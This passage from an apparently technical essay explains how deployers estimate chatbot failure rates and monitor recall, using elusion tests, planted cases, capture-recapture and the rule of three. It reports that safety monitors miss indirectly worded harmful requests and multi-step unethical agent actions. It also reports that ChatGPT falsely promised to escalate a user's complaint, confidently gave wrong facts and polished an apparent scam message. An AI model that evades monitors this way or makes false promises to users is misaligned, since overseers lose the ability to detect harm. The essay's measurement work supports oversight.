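Of the three bugs, only the corruption bug was visible in the output, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters. The routing bug would have been hard to spot by reading answers, but once Anthropic knew the cause, it could count the misrouted requests, presumably from a record of which server had handled each one. The postmortem gives no figure for the share of requests or users affected by the selection bug. Anthropic thought the bug had probably affected some requests to Sonnet 4 but couldn't reproduce it there, and reversed the change for that model as a precaution. A failure's visibility can therefore depend on what the deployer recorded besides the output and whether it knows what to look for.

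The measured rate of the routing bug also depends on whether you count requests or users. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong server. This doesn't conflict with the 16% figure, which is a share of requests to one model in one hour. A low rate per request can become a high rate per user because a person who sends many requests has many chances to meet the bug. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too, which concentrated the bad answers on fewer people.

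Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted on its status page on 9 September during its investigation, reported that the bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be fair as an average over the month, since the share was under 1% for most of August. But a reader would be unlikely to guess that nearly a third of Claude Code users had encountered the bug. The postmortem eight days later also described three bugs, one more than the notice had.

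The share of affected requests also varied by platform. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, the routing bug peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. On Google Cloud's Vertex AI, it affected less than 0.0004% of requests. A business that used Claude only through Vertex AI could have searched all its logs and correctly concluded that its own users were unaffected.

Many of the Claude Code users who encountered the bug may have received one mediocre answer and asked again, while some may have shipped broken code. The routing records do not show which users did which.

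In spring 2026, users complained about problems with Claude Code that Anthropic did not at first reproduce in its evaluations or its staff's own use of the tool. One cause was an instruction, released on 16 April, to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found nothing wrong. When it later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April. It credited users who had sent feedback or posted reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

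Some of those users were angry at how long it had taken. They told the company they felt "gaslit" by its response to their complaints, according to Fortune (2026). The early reports were hard for Anthropic to distinguish from the ordinary variation in user feedback, which includes plenty of complaints about models that haven't changed.

Complaints are also better evidence of a problem than of its cause. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* recounts that some users speculated in 2025 that Anthropic was throttling Claude or had quietly swapped the model. They were right that quality had declined, but Anthropic traced the decline to bugs.

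### Reading users' reactions

Most people who get a bad answer don't file a complaint, but they may show annoyance or disappointment in their next message. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions. Reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for places where the user's mood worsens, without needing to be told which failures to look for. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and group the cases by theme.

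A user's reaction can give a reviewer facts from outside the conversation. One user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT confidently described a different earthquake, and when the user questioned this, it repeated that there was no evidence of a recent one in the area. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. ChatGPT assumed this meant whole rows, and the user later reported that the macro had deleted all of their data. The loss happened on the user's own computer, so OpenAI could find it only because the user reported it.

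The judges also found failures that the users hadn't noticed. In one conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, in what looked like a romance scam. The judge flagged the conversation because it took the pleas in the message as signs that the user was in distress. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The likely victim was the message's recipient, who wasn't in the conversation.

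Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to break the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They are a good place to start looking for violations, but most violations could still be elsewhere. If the user's mood worsens in one conversation in ten, and those conversations are twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they account for only about 18% of all violations, and the other 82% are in conversations where the user's mood did not worsen.

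Those contented users include the ones Sharma and colleagues worried about most. The judges have nothing to find when a user is delighted that a chatbot has confirmed their theory, or calmly accepts a wrong dose and closes the app. The method also covers only users whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It is a good way to discover kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for, but finding no unhappy users would be only weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

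### Finding out what happened afterwards

To learn about harm that the log doesn't record, a deployer has to collect other information, most directly by asking users. For example, it could survey 5,000 users a month after they asked about medicines. Asking whether they had changed a dose or needed medical care would work better than asking whether the chatbot had harmed them, because people who still believe bad advice won't call it harmful. But people who are seriously ill or dead don't answer surveys. If 2,000 users reply and none reports a hospital stay, the deployer has learned nothing about the other 3,000, who may well include the worst cases.

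Complaints take less work to collect. They are more useful if the deployer records them on the same timeline as its software releases, so that it can link a rise like the one on 29 August to a particular change. People who have never used the system, such as the targets of scam messages, also need a way to complain other than a feedback button inside the app.

Outcome records, such as hospital admissions or bank losses, don't depend on anyone deciding to complain. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of electronic health records at a large medical centre found chatbots were associated with worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. In 61% of the cases identified, the patient was in a first episode of psychosis. A review like this can find people who would never have appeared in a deployer's search. But health records mention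 a chatbot only if the patient or a relative brought it up and a clinician wrote it down, and an association doesn't show that the chatbot caused the illness.

The strongest evidence would come from linking deployment logs to hospital records, with users' consent, as drug-safety researchers link prescriptions to hospital admissions. Suppose 30 of 10,000 users who received bad advice went into hospital within a month, compared with 20 of 10,000 similar users who received sound advice. The difference suggests about ten extra admissions, though with numbers this small it could easily be due to chance. Even if the bad advice did cause ten admissions, nobody could tell from the totals which of the 30 users it had harmed.

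Harmful cases found outside the log can also help estimate the share of such cases that leave a recognisable trace in it. The deployer can gather, say, 50 cases from complaints, surveys and hospitals, look up the conversations, and mix them with ordinary ones for review by people who don't know the outcomes. If the reviewers pick out 35 of the 50, the estimated share is 70%. The true share may be lower, because people probably report the more obvious cases.

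If they pick out only ten, the share is 20%, so even a search that covered every record and detected every trace would have only a 20% chance of finding a given harmful case.

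## How much a monitor misses

In the first section's example, the deployer could calculate its monitor's precision by checking the flags, but not its recall, because the 200 failures the monitor missed were somewhere among nearly 90 million conversations. Finding each one by reading at random would take about 450,000 conversations.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents for the ones they must hand to the other side. Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that nobody can know the recall of a particular search with confidence, and that estimates usually have large margins of error. One reason is that people disagree about what counts as relevant. They would expect an expert who judged every document to score only about 65% on both recall and precision when a second expert checked the results. Two doctors might also disagree about whether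 a chatbot's advice to skip an evening dose was a failure, so a recall figure depends on whose judgement the deployer used.

### Recall across several stages

Many searches have more than one stage, often a quick filter followed by a more careful reader. If the filter passes on 90% of the true cases and the reader catches 80% of those, the search catches 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The 80% has to be measured on cases that passed the filter, which may be easier to catch than average. Grossman and Cormack give a three-stage example. Keywords catch 70% of the relevant documents, software catches 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the relevant documents the software passes on, for an overall recall of 42%. They complain that vendors talk as if only the software's recall mattered.

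Human review is also a stage, because a flag is useful only if someone acts on it. If reviewers have time to open only half of the flags, 72% becomes 36%. The small OpenAI team that, according to Pulitzer Center, could not keep up with disturbing messages may have been such a bottleneck.

ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks for nearly a month in the belief that the world's fate was in his hands. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of Brooks's transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. This suggests that the tools could detect the problem and that better detection alone might not have helped, although it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag at the time.

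### Labelled test sets

The simplest way to estimate recall is to have people label a set of conversations and then run the monitor on it. The test is easy to run and repeat, but the result applies only to failures like the ones in the set. These failures often come from public benchmarks or cases the deployer already knows about, and both sources probably contain too many obvious failures.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and used three versions of each, with the same aim but blunt, direct or indirect wording. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once in eight tries. The model refused the blunt version but answered the direct or indirect version of 344 requests,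 and 297 of these got at least one answer that two separate graders both rated harmful.

Karne then ran seven monitors on the requests, each set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The first four in the table read the text, and the other three read the model's activations (its internal numerical state as it processes the request). The figures are for indirectly worded requests.

| Monitor | Flagged, of requests the model refused | Flagged, of requests the model answered |
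|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% |

A deployer looking for harm cares about the requests that the model answered, since a refusal gives the user nothing harmful. When the requests were worded directly, Llama Guard 3 flagged 77% of them but only 35% of the ones the model answered. Suppose a deployer took 77% as the monitor's recall and confirmed 35 flagged cases in which the model had answered a harmful request. The deployer would estimate that the model had answered about 45 harmful requests in total, when the real number was about 100.

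The gap may be partly fixable. When Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on all three wordings, its recall on answered requests rose from 24% to 89%, though it also raised some extra false alarms on harmless text. A monitor that read the model's answer as well as the request might also do better than the four text monitors.

Activation monitors are supposed to catch harmful requests even when the model complies. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 versions on 15 models. The monitors separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests were similar to their training examples. The researchers then tested 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones sound more innocent or harmless ones more alarming. The models themselves refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests, while the published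 version of Latent Guard caught 23% at the same rate of false alarms.

Reading the activations just before the model began its reply raised this to 44%. But that version largely detected the model's inclination to refuse. Much of its advantage came from replies that hedged or declined in unusual words, which the automatic check had counted as answers. A monitor of this kind is least useful when the model has no inclination to refuse.

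Both studies concern users who ask for something harmful. The user in the running example asked an innocent question and got bad advice, so the studies' percentages don't apply to that failure. A monitor built from the same model could still miss the bad advice, because it may classify the same wrong dose as correct.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests monitors on records that stop before anything overtly wrong happens. Half of its 1,000 step-by-step task records lead to an unethical act that the monitor doesn't see. In one, someone publishes admissions criteria, adjusts their weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step looks legitimate, but together they prepare the way for favouring candidates chosen in advance.

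Human annotators achieved an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.907. Three versions of Qwen3Guard scored between 0.18 and 0.26. Because half of the records lead to an unethical act, these scores imply that the best of the three missed roughly 70% to 85% of the unethical records, and the worst 80% to 90%. General-purpose models did much better, with Gemma3-27B at 0.839. But F1 can make a monitor look better than it is. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is exactly what a monitor gets by flagging everything.

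A deployer searching old logs usually has the whole record, so its task is easier than the benchmark's. The benchmark matches the deployer's task more closely when the harmful step happens outside the log, such as when a user misuses an agent's work elsewhere.

### Planted cases

A deployer can also write artificial failures, insert them among real conversations and count how many the search finds. Unlike a test of the monitor alone, this can cover every stage of the search, including review, as long as the reviewers don't know which cases are artificial.

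Even a search that finds every planted case leaves some doubt about its recall. If the search has a recall of *r* and each case is an independent test, the chance that it finds all *n* planted cases is *rⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the value of *r* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) lists such bounds for document review. Finding eight of eight cases shows a recall of at least 69%, and finding 14 of 14 shows at least 81%. A search that misses one case needs 22 planted cases to show 80% recall, and one that misses two needs 30. By the same formula, a deployer that wants to show 95% recall has to plant 59 cases and find them all.

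These bounds hold only for failures like the planted ones, and people can plant only the kinds of failure they have thought of. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones. A real user might mention a medicine once, misspell it and return to it forty messages later, while a staff member writing a test will probably make the bad advice obvious. Adapting real complaints makes the cases more natural, but complaints cover only failures that somebody noticed.

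Reviewers may also recognise a planted case, or learn from a colleague that a test is under way. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the expected answer to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. Investigators found that Hans answered correctly only when the questioner knew the answer.

### Reading what the monitor did not flag

Legal review has a more direct check, called an elusion test. People read a random sample of the documents that a search left behind to estimate elusion, the share of those left-behind documents that are relevant. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered an elusion test in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a drug-pricing dispute. Both sides had agreed to search by keyword, but Mallinckrodt objected that checking the remaining documents would be expensive. The court replied that any search misses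 some relevant documents, and that a random sample can show how many.

The plaintiffs had asked for a margin of error of 2% with 95% confidence, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399 among people who do this work. Grossman and Cormack warn that the 2% is less impressive than it sounds, because the margin of error for recall is several times larger.

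A patent case from 2023 shows how misleading a low elusion can be. The court-appointed special master, Favro, in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, reviewed a test in which Deal Genius had read 2,397 leftover documents and found two relevant ones, an elusion of 0.08%. But there were 662,502 leftover documents by then, so Favro calculated that about 530 relevant ones remained. Deal Genius had produced only 54 documents after redoing its searches. If those were all that the searches had found, their recall was about 9%. (With only two relevant documents in the sample, this is a very rough figure.)

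O2COOL then proposed another search term, which returned 28 documents from the leftovers, all of them relevant. The elusion test's random sample had contained none of the 28, but a sample of that size would miss them all about nine times in ten, and they fit easily within the estimated 530. The test had therefore worked reasonably well, although Favro thought the new documents cast doubt on it. A rate of 0.08% sounds negligible, but here it amounted to hundreds of documents.

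Chatbot failures can be far rarer than relevant documents in a lawsuit. In the running example, the monitor missed 200 of the 1,000 failures, and a random sample of 2,400 unflagged conversations would contain none of them 99.5% of the time. If the monitor had missed 920, the sample would still contain none 97.6% of the time, so the test could hardly distinguish a recall of 80% from one of 8%.

Repeating the test until it gives a good result makes the test less reliable. Some legal teams read a sample, improve the search if they find anything relevant, and stop once a sample contains nothing relevant. Lewis and colleagues point out that this favours lucky samples. Suppose a poor monitor has a 30% chance of passing each test, and the changes between tests don't help much. It has about an 83% chance of passing at least once in five tests.

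### Comparing two channels

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. A deployer can treat its monitor as one catch and its users' reports as the other.

Suppose the monitor finds 40 confirmed cases, users report 20, and 10 cases are on both lists. The monitor found half of the cases that users reported. If those are typical of all cases, the monitor's recall is about 50%, so the 40 cases it found suggest a total of about 80. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 20 / 10 = 80. The two lists together contain 50 different cases, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

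This requires no random reading and uses real failures. But the calculation assumes that users are no more likely to report a case the monitor found than one it missed. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 80 are blatant and 920 are too subtle for either users or the monitor to notice. The monitor finds 40 of the blatant cases, users report 20, and 10 overlap. The deployer sees the same three numbers and again estimates 80 cases, but the monitor's recall is 4%.

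The estimate can also be too high. If the monitor blocks many of the answers it flags, users never see those answers and can't report them, so the overlap shrinks. If it shrinks to two, the formula gives 400 cases. But the estimate can be too low if staff add every user report to the monitor's list before comparing the two, because all 20 reports will then overlap and the monitor will seem to have a recall of 100%.

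Reports can also get lost. When Brooks tried to report his experience to OpenAI, ChatGPT told him that it would escalate the conversation for review, which Adler describes as a false promise. Losing half of the reports at random would have little effect on the estimate, because the overlap would also fall by about half. But the users who accept such a promise may be those who trust the chatbot most, and their cases may differ from those of users who contact the company directly.

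Adding channels, such as staff tests or complaints to regulators, can help reveal some of these dependencies. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document review, estimating how many relevant documents the reviewers have yet to find. The method worked well in simulations, but no method of this kind can count cases that every channel is certain to miss.

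### Monitors that miss the same cases

A second monitor used as the second channel produces plenty of data and doesn't depend on users, but it may miss the same cases as the first. If each monitor misses 30% of cases, both miss 9% if their misses are independent, and 30% if they miss exactly the same cases.

Karne found that 15 of the 21 pairs of monitors missed cases together more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Of the 344 requests that the model answered only when they were softer, the two best monitors let through 153 and 177. If their misses had been independent, about 79 would have got past both, but every pair in the study let through at least 108.

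A capture-recapture estimate from those two monitors would therefore have been far too low. They caught 191 and 167 requests, and at least 122 requests must have been caught by both. The formula gives at most 261 requests in total, of which both monitors would have missed at most 25. There were actually 344, and both monitors missed at least 108.

Karne traces the shared misses to explicit wording, which the model and the monitors both treat as a sign of harm. A monitor can also miss an incident because it accepts the model's mistaken account of its situation, as one of Anthropic's offline monitors did in a later test. Adding more monitors of the same kind won't help much with either problem. In Karne's study, all seven monitors combined, held to a total false-alarm rate of 1%, let through 184 of the 344 requests, more than the best single monitor did.

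### The scan of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's two-stage scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again, but four is a small sample. The 95% lower bound on recall is about 47%, because a scan with that recall would still find all four one time in 20. If recall were 47%, finding four incidents would suggest a total of eight or nine.

Even that bound assumes that the four were a fair sample of the incidents the scan was looking for, and they probably weren't. Anthropic had already found them with earlier searches, and all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same outside firm. An incident in a different setting might look quite different to Claude. Capture-recapture gives an even more optimistic estimate. The earlier searches and the wider scan found the same four incidents, so the estimated total is 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none missed. But the calculation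 is worthless if incidents that were easy for the earlier searches to find were also easy for the wider scan.

An elusion test wouldn't settle the matter either. Suppose Anthropic read a random 10,000 of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage didn't flag, and found nothing. By the rule of three (three divided by the number examined), the true rate could still be as high as three in 10,000, or about 140,000 cases. Nobody has reason to think there are that many, but the sample couldn't rule it out. Lowering the limit to 100 cases would require reading about 14 million transcripts.

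The first stage, which looked for signs of internet access, may well have high recall, since a model can hardly break into an outside system without an address appearing in the transcript. The second stage is harder to judge, because Claude had to tell real intrusions from the many simulated attacks in cybersecurity tests. Planting cases would be a more practical way to test both stages than reading transcripts at random. Anthropic could write 59 varied incidents, some of them outside cybersecurity, and hide them among the 481 million transcripts. Finding all 59 would show a recall of at least 95% for incidents of those kinds.

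### Correcting a count for the monitor's errors

If a deployer knows its monitor's recall and false-positive rate, it can estimate prevalence from the share of records that the monitor flags. The standard method is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *s* be the monitor's recall, *f* the share of failure-free records that it wrongly flags, and *π* the true prevalence. The share of all records that it flags, *a*, is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

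*a* = *sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*).

Solving for the prevalence gives

*π* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for cases where a language model is the judge. The formula works well when the problem is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used it to estimate how many skills, or add-on packages for AI agents, have security vulnerabilities. The detector flagged 26.1% of the skills, with a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected figure is (26.1 − 5.8) / (82.5 − 5.8), or 26.5%. This is almost the same as the raw figure because the misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

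The correction becomes unreliable when real failures are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the running example's 90 million conversations. With 1,000 real failures and a recall of 80%, it produces 800 correct flags and about 900,000 false ones. The formula's numerator is then the difference between two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in *f* is enough to exceed it.

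The deployer has to estimate *f* by running the monitor on conversations known to be free of failures. With 10,000 of them, the estimate could easily be 0.9% or 1.1% by chance. The formula gives about 115,000 failures at 0.9% and about minus 113,000 at 1.1%.

Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a comparison of AI and human reviews of scientific papers, where a language model judged whether two reviewers had made the same point. The model's false-positive rate was 3.2%, so the corrected estimate is zero whenever the model labels less than 3.2% of pairs as similar. This is reasonable when similar pairs are common enough to measure. But a deployer that did the same with rare failures could report a prevalence of zero when its method couldn't measure anything so small.

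A monitor that barely distinguishes failures from ordinary records causes a similar problem, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains. If its recall is 20% and its false-positive rate is 15%, the formula's denominator is 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by 20 percentage points. The formula also assumes that recall is the same in the test set as in real traffic, and Karne's results cast doubt on that assumption.

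If reviewers can read every flag, they can remove the false alarms themselves, and the deployer no longer needs *f*. The deployer can then estimate the total number of cases by dividing the confirmed cases by the recall. With 800 confirmed cases and an assumed recall of 80%, the estimate is 1,000. If the true recall is 20%, the estimate should be 4,000.

When the monitor flags nothing, this calculation gives zero whatever the recall. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of a company's live conversations with transaction agents in which an AI judge flagged nothing, although the batch contained failures. The paper puts the judge's recall at about 20% and concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about how common failures are.

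The 20% is the share of failure patterns the judge catches, not its chance of catching each individual failure. If the judge cannot detect a pattern, it can miss every failure of that kind, however many occur, without raising a flag. If it instead had an independent 20% chance of catching each failure, a batch with 14 failures would produce at least one flag about 96% of the time.

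## What finding no cases in a sample shows

Running a monitor over 100 million conversations can be expensive, so a deployer may search only some of them. Suppose it has a searchable record of every conversation and picks 1 million at random, a sampling fraction of 1%. The monitor has a recall of 80%, staff check every flag, and they find no other case of the bad advice. This is weak evidence that the reported case was the only one, because staff could easily find no others even if hundreds of other users had received the same advice.

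### The rule of three

Assume for now that the monitor catches every failure it reads. Let *p* be the prevalence per conversation. A conversation picked at random is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* conversations in a sample are free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as the prevalence rises. Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the prevalence for which it has fallen to 5%:

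(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For a sample of 1 million, the limit is three per million, or 300 of the 100 million conversations. A deployer that wants 99% confidence instead of 95% can replace the 3 with 4.6.

The 95% means that if the prevalence were above the limit, a sample with no cases would turn up less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the prevalence has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how likely different prevalences were before the search.

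Doctors know the formula from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to one of its examples. About 15 in every 10,000 patients have a serious reaction to an existing contrast agent, a substance that makes organs easier to see on a scan. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has the reaction. The upper limit on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions about 78% of the time.

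Eypasch and colleagues wanted surgeons to learn the rule because keyhole surgery was growing fast and some surgeons were claiming that none of their patients had died or had complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12% across the series, so some were too small to rule out a risk that no surgeon would accept.

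The rule limits the prevalence, but people sometimes misread it as a limit on the number of future cases. Finding no failures in a million conversations doesn't make it safe to say that the next million will contain at most three. If the prevalence were three per million, the next million would contain more than three failures about a third of the time. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) puts the confidence in a forecast of at most three at between 87.5% and 93.75%, and suggests a limit of four instead.

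### Allowing for missed cases

The monitor in the example misses one failure in five. If its recall is *R*, a randomly chosen conversation contains a failure that the monitor catches with probability *pR*, so *pR* replaces *p* in the derivation and the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/(*nR*).

When *n* is 1 million and *R* is 0.8, this is 3.75 per million. A search that found no cases is therefore compatible with up to about 375 conversations containing the same bad advice.

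*R* has to cover the whole search, including the checks staff make on flagged conversations. Similarly, in veterinary surveys, vets retest every positive animal to weed out false alarms. USDA APHIS, the US agriculture department's animal health service, warns that retesting also lowers the chance of recognising a real infection, and that survey designers need to allow for this. If staff wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real cases that the monitor flags, recall falls to 72% and the limit rises to about 417 conversations.

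The deployer also has to choose a value for recall, which it knows only roughly. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) found no existing monitoring tool that guarantees what share of cases it misses. If tests show only that recall is at least 50%, the deployer should use 50%, which gives a limit of 600 conversations.

The limit is a worst case, and a deployer may also want a best guess. Dividing zero cases by a million conversations gives zero, which is hard to justify from a 1% sample. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) and apply it to a hospital that changed how it checks the placement of feeding tubes. Before the change, the estimated risk of a serious complication was 0.4%. In the next 125 insertions nothing went wrong. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.4%, which is too high to show that the new procedure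 is better. The estimate from 2/(5*n*) is 0.32%, slightly below the earlier risk.

In the chatbot example, the same method, adjusted for recall, gives about 50 conversations. That number comes from a mathematical criterion for keeping the error small, not from evidence about the chatbot, so the deployer shouldn't report that about 50 users were affected. But Quigley and colleagues are right that upper limits are awkward to use in further calculations. If a deployer multiplies a worst-case number of failures by a worst-case chance of injury, the result is more pessimistic than either figure, and its confidence level is unknown.

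### A low rate and zero

Suppose exactly *k* other conversations contain the bad advice. Each has a probability *f* of being in the sample, where *f* is the sampling fraction, and a probability *R* of being recognised if it is. The search therefore finds any one case with probability *fR* and misses it with probability 1 − *fR*. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all *k* cases is about

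(1 − *fR*)ᵏ.

*Important formulae for surveillance* (Sergeant, 2012) gives the same formula for diseased animals in a herd. The table shows the chance that a search with 80% recall finds nothing.

| Other cases | 1 million searched | 50 million searched | All 100 million searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 36% | 4% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 0.6% | Under 0.001% |
| 100 | 44.8% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |
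| 375 | 4.9% | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

If one other user received the advice, the search of 1 million conversations had only a 0.8% chance of finding that case. A deployer that started with a 20% probability of exactly one other case, and 80% of none, would lower the 20% only to 19.9% after finding nothing. If there were 1,000 other cases, the search would have missed them all only about once in 3,000 times, so finding nothing is good evidence against that many.

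To rule out ten or more cases with 95% confidence, the deployer would have to search about 32 million conversations, and to rule out two or more, about 97 million. It can't rule out even a single case at that confidence with its current monitor, because a search of all 100 million conversations would still miss one 20% of the time. To do so, the deployer would need a better monitor as well as a bigger sample, with recall of at least 95% if it searched every conversation.

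Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes the same problem in safety tests, where a developer sends a model a set of harmful requests and counts the harmful answers. With 520 requests, the size of one widely used test set, finding no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is useful evidence for the lower rate. But the same result is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%. For the rarest harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop asking for bigger tests and look for other kinds of evidence. If the failure has a known trigger, a deployer's best alternative may be the code and release dates.

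The table assumes that the monitor misses each case independently. If the monitor can't recognise 20% of the ways a chatbot might phrase the advice, and one faulty update gave all the other cases the same phrasing, a full search would have a 20% chance of missing them all, whether there were two or 2,000. A search that found nothing could then not rule out any number of cases, however large, with 95% confidence, and the limit of 375 from the sample would no longer hold either.

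In their preregistered test, Williams and colleagues assumed that their procedure would recognise any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. Having ten examples rather than one makes recognition more likely only if the procedure's misses are at least partly independent.

### Requests and users

As Claude's routing bug showed, a failure rate can be much lower per request than per user. Suppose one request in 10,000 produces bad advice and each user makes 500 requests. If the failures are independent, the share of users who get at least one bad answer is

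1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰,

or about 4.9%. With a million such users, the deployer could truthfully say that 99.99% of requests were fine while roughly 49,000 people had received bad advice.

Fewer users are affected when failures are concentrated on the same people. Suppose a million users make 500 million requests, and 50,000 of those go wrong. If each failure affects a different user, 50,000 users, or 5%, are affected. If each affected user gets ten bad answers, only 5,000 users, or 0.5%, are affected. The failure rate per request is the same in both cases, so the deployer can't use it to work out how many people to warn.

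The sample of 1 million conversations also leaves unclear how many people could be affected. If the 100 million conversations come from a million users with 100 each, the 375 conversations that the search can't rule out might involve 375 people or as few as four. If they involve 375 people, the rate is 3.75 per million conversations but 375 per million users.

### Clustered samples

Drawing 1 million separate conversations may be inconvenient, and a deployer that wants a rate per user might instead pick 10,000 accounts at random and search all 100 conversations in each. These million conversations are not independent evidence, because one person's conversations tend to be about the same medicines and to use the same settings and model version. If the failure affects either all of an account's conversations or none of them, reading more than one conversation per account gives no further evidence.

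In that extreme case the effective sample is 10,000 accounts. The rule of three gives a limit of three per 10,000, or 300 of the million accounts, and those accounts contain 30,000 conversations. (Recall hardly matters here, because the monitor has 100 chances to catch each affected account.)

Most failures probably lie somewhere between the extremes. Survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the sample size by the design effect,

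1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of conversations per account and *ρ* measures how alike the conversations within an account are. If they are no more alike than conversations from different accounts, *ρ* is 0, and if they all share the same outcome, it is 1. With 100 conversations per account and *ρ* at 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so a million conversations count as about 92,000. With 80% recall, the limit rises from 375 conversations to about 4,100.

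A sample with no cases contains no information about *ρ*, because we can't tell whether failures cluster without seeing some. The deployer has to use a value from an earlier failure or try several values. The deployer can avoid the correction by drawing conversations individually at random, because the rule of three then holds for the rate per conversation even if failures cluster.

### How vets show that a country is free of a disease

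A country that exports cattle may need to show that its herds are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the methods for doing this, explain that absolute proof is impossible because it would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Vets instead choose a design prevalence, a low level that they expect the infection to reach or exceed if it is present at all. They then calculate the chance that their survey would have found at least one case at that level. They start from the hypothesis that the infection is present, so the country has to provide evidence that it is absent.

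Until the late 1990s, most surveys assumed a perfect test or an infinitely large population. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, dropped both assumptions. Their method accounts for false positives as well as missed cases, so a survey can support freedom from disease even if a few animals test positive. According to *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, if the number of positive tests is no higher than a set cut-off, a vet can conclude with, for example, 95% confidence that the prevalence is below the design prevalence.

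When staff can rule out every false alarm, a simpler formula gives the chance that the search finds at least one case: 1 − (1 − *PR*)ⁿ, where *P* is the design prevalence. In the chatbot example, a design prevalence of ten per million, or 1,000 conversations, gives a 99.97% chance. The chance falls to 55% at one per million and 0.8% at one in 100 million. A deployer could make the same search look excellent or useless by choosing the design prevalence afterwards, so it needs to publish its choice before it searches.

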